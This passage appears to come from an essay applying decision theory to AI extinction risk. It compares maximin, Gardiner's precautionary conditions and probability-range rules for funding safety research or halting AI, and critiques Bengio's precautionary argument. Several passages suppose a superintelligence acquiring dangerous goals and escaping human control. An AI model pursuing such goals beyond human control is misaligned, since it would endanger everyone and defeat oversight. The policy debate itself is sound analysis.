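But stopping AI development is also dangerous. People would go on dying of diseases that AI might have cured, and a halt in some countries might let less careful countries build the technology first. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued more generally in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks.

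Someone who thinks creating a new danger is worse than failing to remove an old one can set aside deaths from disease. They would still have to weigh the dangers a halt would create, such as losing the race to a government that takes more risks.

AI researchers themselves are divided in much the same way. In the December 2024 survey, 72% wanted more safety research, but 34% would have felt most optimistic with faster AI progress and 34% with slower progress, according to Portfolio. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The surveys asked different questions, so they don't show how far opinion has moved.

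### Choosing the least bad worst case

The maximin rule uses no probabilities. Someone following it chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Taken literally, the rule counts against unproven research. Extinction is the worst outcome whether or not a government funds a programme that may fail, but not funding it saves money. The rule also fails to decide between building AI and halting. Building it might kill everyone, but halting might leave humanity without the technology to stop an engineered pandemic from doing the same. People can dismiss the second possibility as far-fetched only by judging how probable it is, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

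Philosophers and lawyers have therefore tried to say when maximin is reasonable. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), adapts conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option secures.
- The other options have outcomes they cannot accept.
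- The outcomes they consider are realistic possibilities.

The case for a halt depends mostly on the second condition. Vermeer in effect denies that people meet it, saying that shutting AI down makes sense only if people don't care much about its benefits, and that they care a lot. Someone with an incurable cancer would agree with him, but a healthy 30-year-old who is content with life as it is might not. A temporary halt comes closer to meeting the condition because it would only delay most of the benefits, although some people would die before receiving them.

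A $30 million research programme easily meets the condition, because a society gives up almost nothing by paying for it. But the research doesn't guarantee any minimum outcome, since everyone might still die. Gardiner's conditions therefore support it only loosely, as a cheap measure against an unacceptable outcome. Vermeer supports safety research because it can also reduce smaller harms that are more certain to occur, which makes it worthwhile even for people who don't believe in the extinction risk.

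In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for most regulation, but allows that it may make sense when the worst case is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities. He thinks the choice becomes much harder when removing the danger would be very costly or would eliminate very large gains. He also warns regulators about "miracles", extraordinary benefits whose probability is equally unknown. By these tests, cheap research is easy to justify, but halting AI is hard to judge because the technology that might kill everyone might also cure most diseases.

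### Using a range of probabilities

People who can't defend a single probability may still be able to defend a range. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed calculating each option's expected value for every probability in the range, then choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

Suppose the risk of extinction from AI is somewhere between 0.4% and 10%, and AI's benefits are worth as much as saving 200 million lives. The expected value of building AI is then between a gain of 168 million lives and a loss of 600 million. If halting only gives up the benefits, its expected value is zero, so the cautious rule favours halting.

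The answer can change if halting is also dangerous. Suppose AI would have removed other extinction risks of unknown size. If those risks might be as high as 1%, halting could lead to 80 million expected deaths, and the rule still favours it. If they might be as high as 10%, that figure rises to 800 million, and the rule favours building. The rule switches from halting to building at 7.5%. If other dangers were about 0.1% a year, the risk from a ten-year pause would be well below that threshold, but the risk from a permanent ban might not be. The example also assumes that a halt would stop all developers. If some carried on, some of the AI risk would remain.

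Another rule permits any option that is best for at least one probability in the range. In this example, ignoring other dangers, building is best if the risk is below 2.5% and halting is best if it is higher. The rule therefore permits both and does not help the government choose between them.

The cheap research programme does much better, saving between 64,000 and 1.6 million expected lives over the same range, compared with about 8,000 for the malaria charity. But this calculation treats only the size of the risk as uncertain. If the share of the risk that the research removes could be anywhere from zero to 0.2%, the programme's lowest value is zero, and the charity is the better choice under the rule. If the research might speed up dangerous AI, its lowest value is negative.

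Whether this rule supports unproven research depends on which mistake the funder most wants to avoid. A funder who mainly fears wasting money should choose the charity. The precautionary principle is about serious and irreversible damage, and a wasted $30 million is neither, so by that principle the research is worth funding. The same reasoning supports checking whether a programme could make AI more dangerous, because that would be the kind of damage the principle is meant to prevent.

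A range also contains information that a single figure omits. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe due to out-of-control AI, but prefers to show the whole distribution and argues that averages are misleading. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The middle value is 1%, but the average is 3.7%. Someone who must decide now and wants to minimise expected deaths should still use the average. The spread matters more to someone who can wait, because research could show which of the three values is correct and change the decision.

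### Bengio's appeal to precaution

Bengio argues for precaution without relying on a specific probability of extinction. He argues that superintelligence is plausible, that it could acquire dangerous goals (most simply because a person gives it some), and that nobody knows how to control it. Because the stakes are so high, he wants "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". He says decision theory leads to the precautionary principle under such uncertainty.

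That last step is hasty, because weighing probabilities and benefits, as standard decision theory requires, can justify taking a risk that a strong precautionary principle would forbid. But his argument does show that the danger is a realistic possibility, and under the weak version of the principle, that is enough to justify inexpensive research.

He answers the charge of Pascal's wager by saying that a probability of 5%, the median in the 2023 survey, is not tiny, and that the losses need not be infinite for the danger to deserve attention. The first point relies on a poll, and Bengio thinks such polls are an important signal but can't be the only basis for policy. He trusts them roughly as he would trust economists' long-term predictions, which seems generous, because economists can eventually compare their predictions with what happened. The first point would also hold for the superforecasters'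 0.38%, which isn't tiny either, but neither figure is the probability that a programme will make a difference. The second point is stronger, because the comparison with the malaria charity counts only people now alive and needs neither infinite losses nor an exact probability.

Bengio applies the strong version of the precautionary principle to halting. In his ideal case of perfect coordination, nobody runs an experiment with a non-trivial risk of creating an uncontrolled AI. He presents this as a delay, but he also wants the probability of extinction to be infinitesimal, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that. If the limit were one in 100 million, and a flawed safety argument would leave a 1% risk, developers would need an argument with less than a one in a million chance of being flawed. Nobody is likely to have that much confidence in an argument about a new technology, so the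 delay could last indefinitely.
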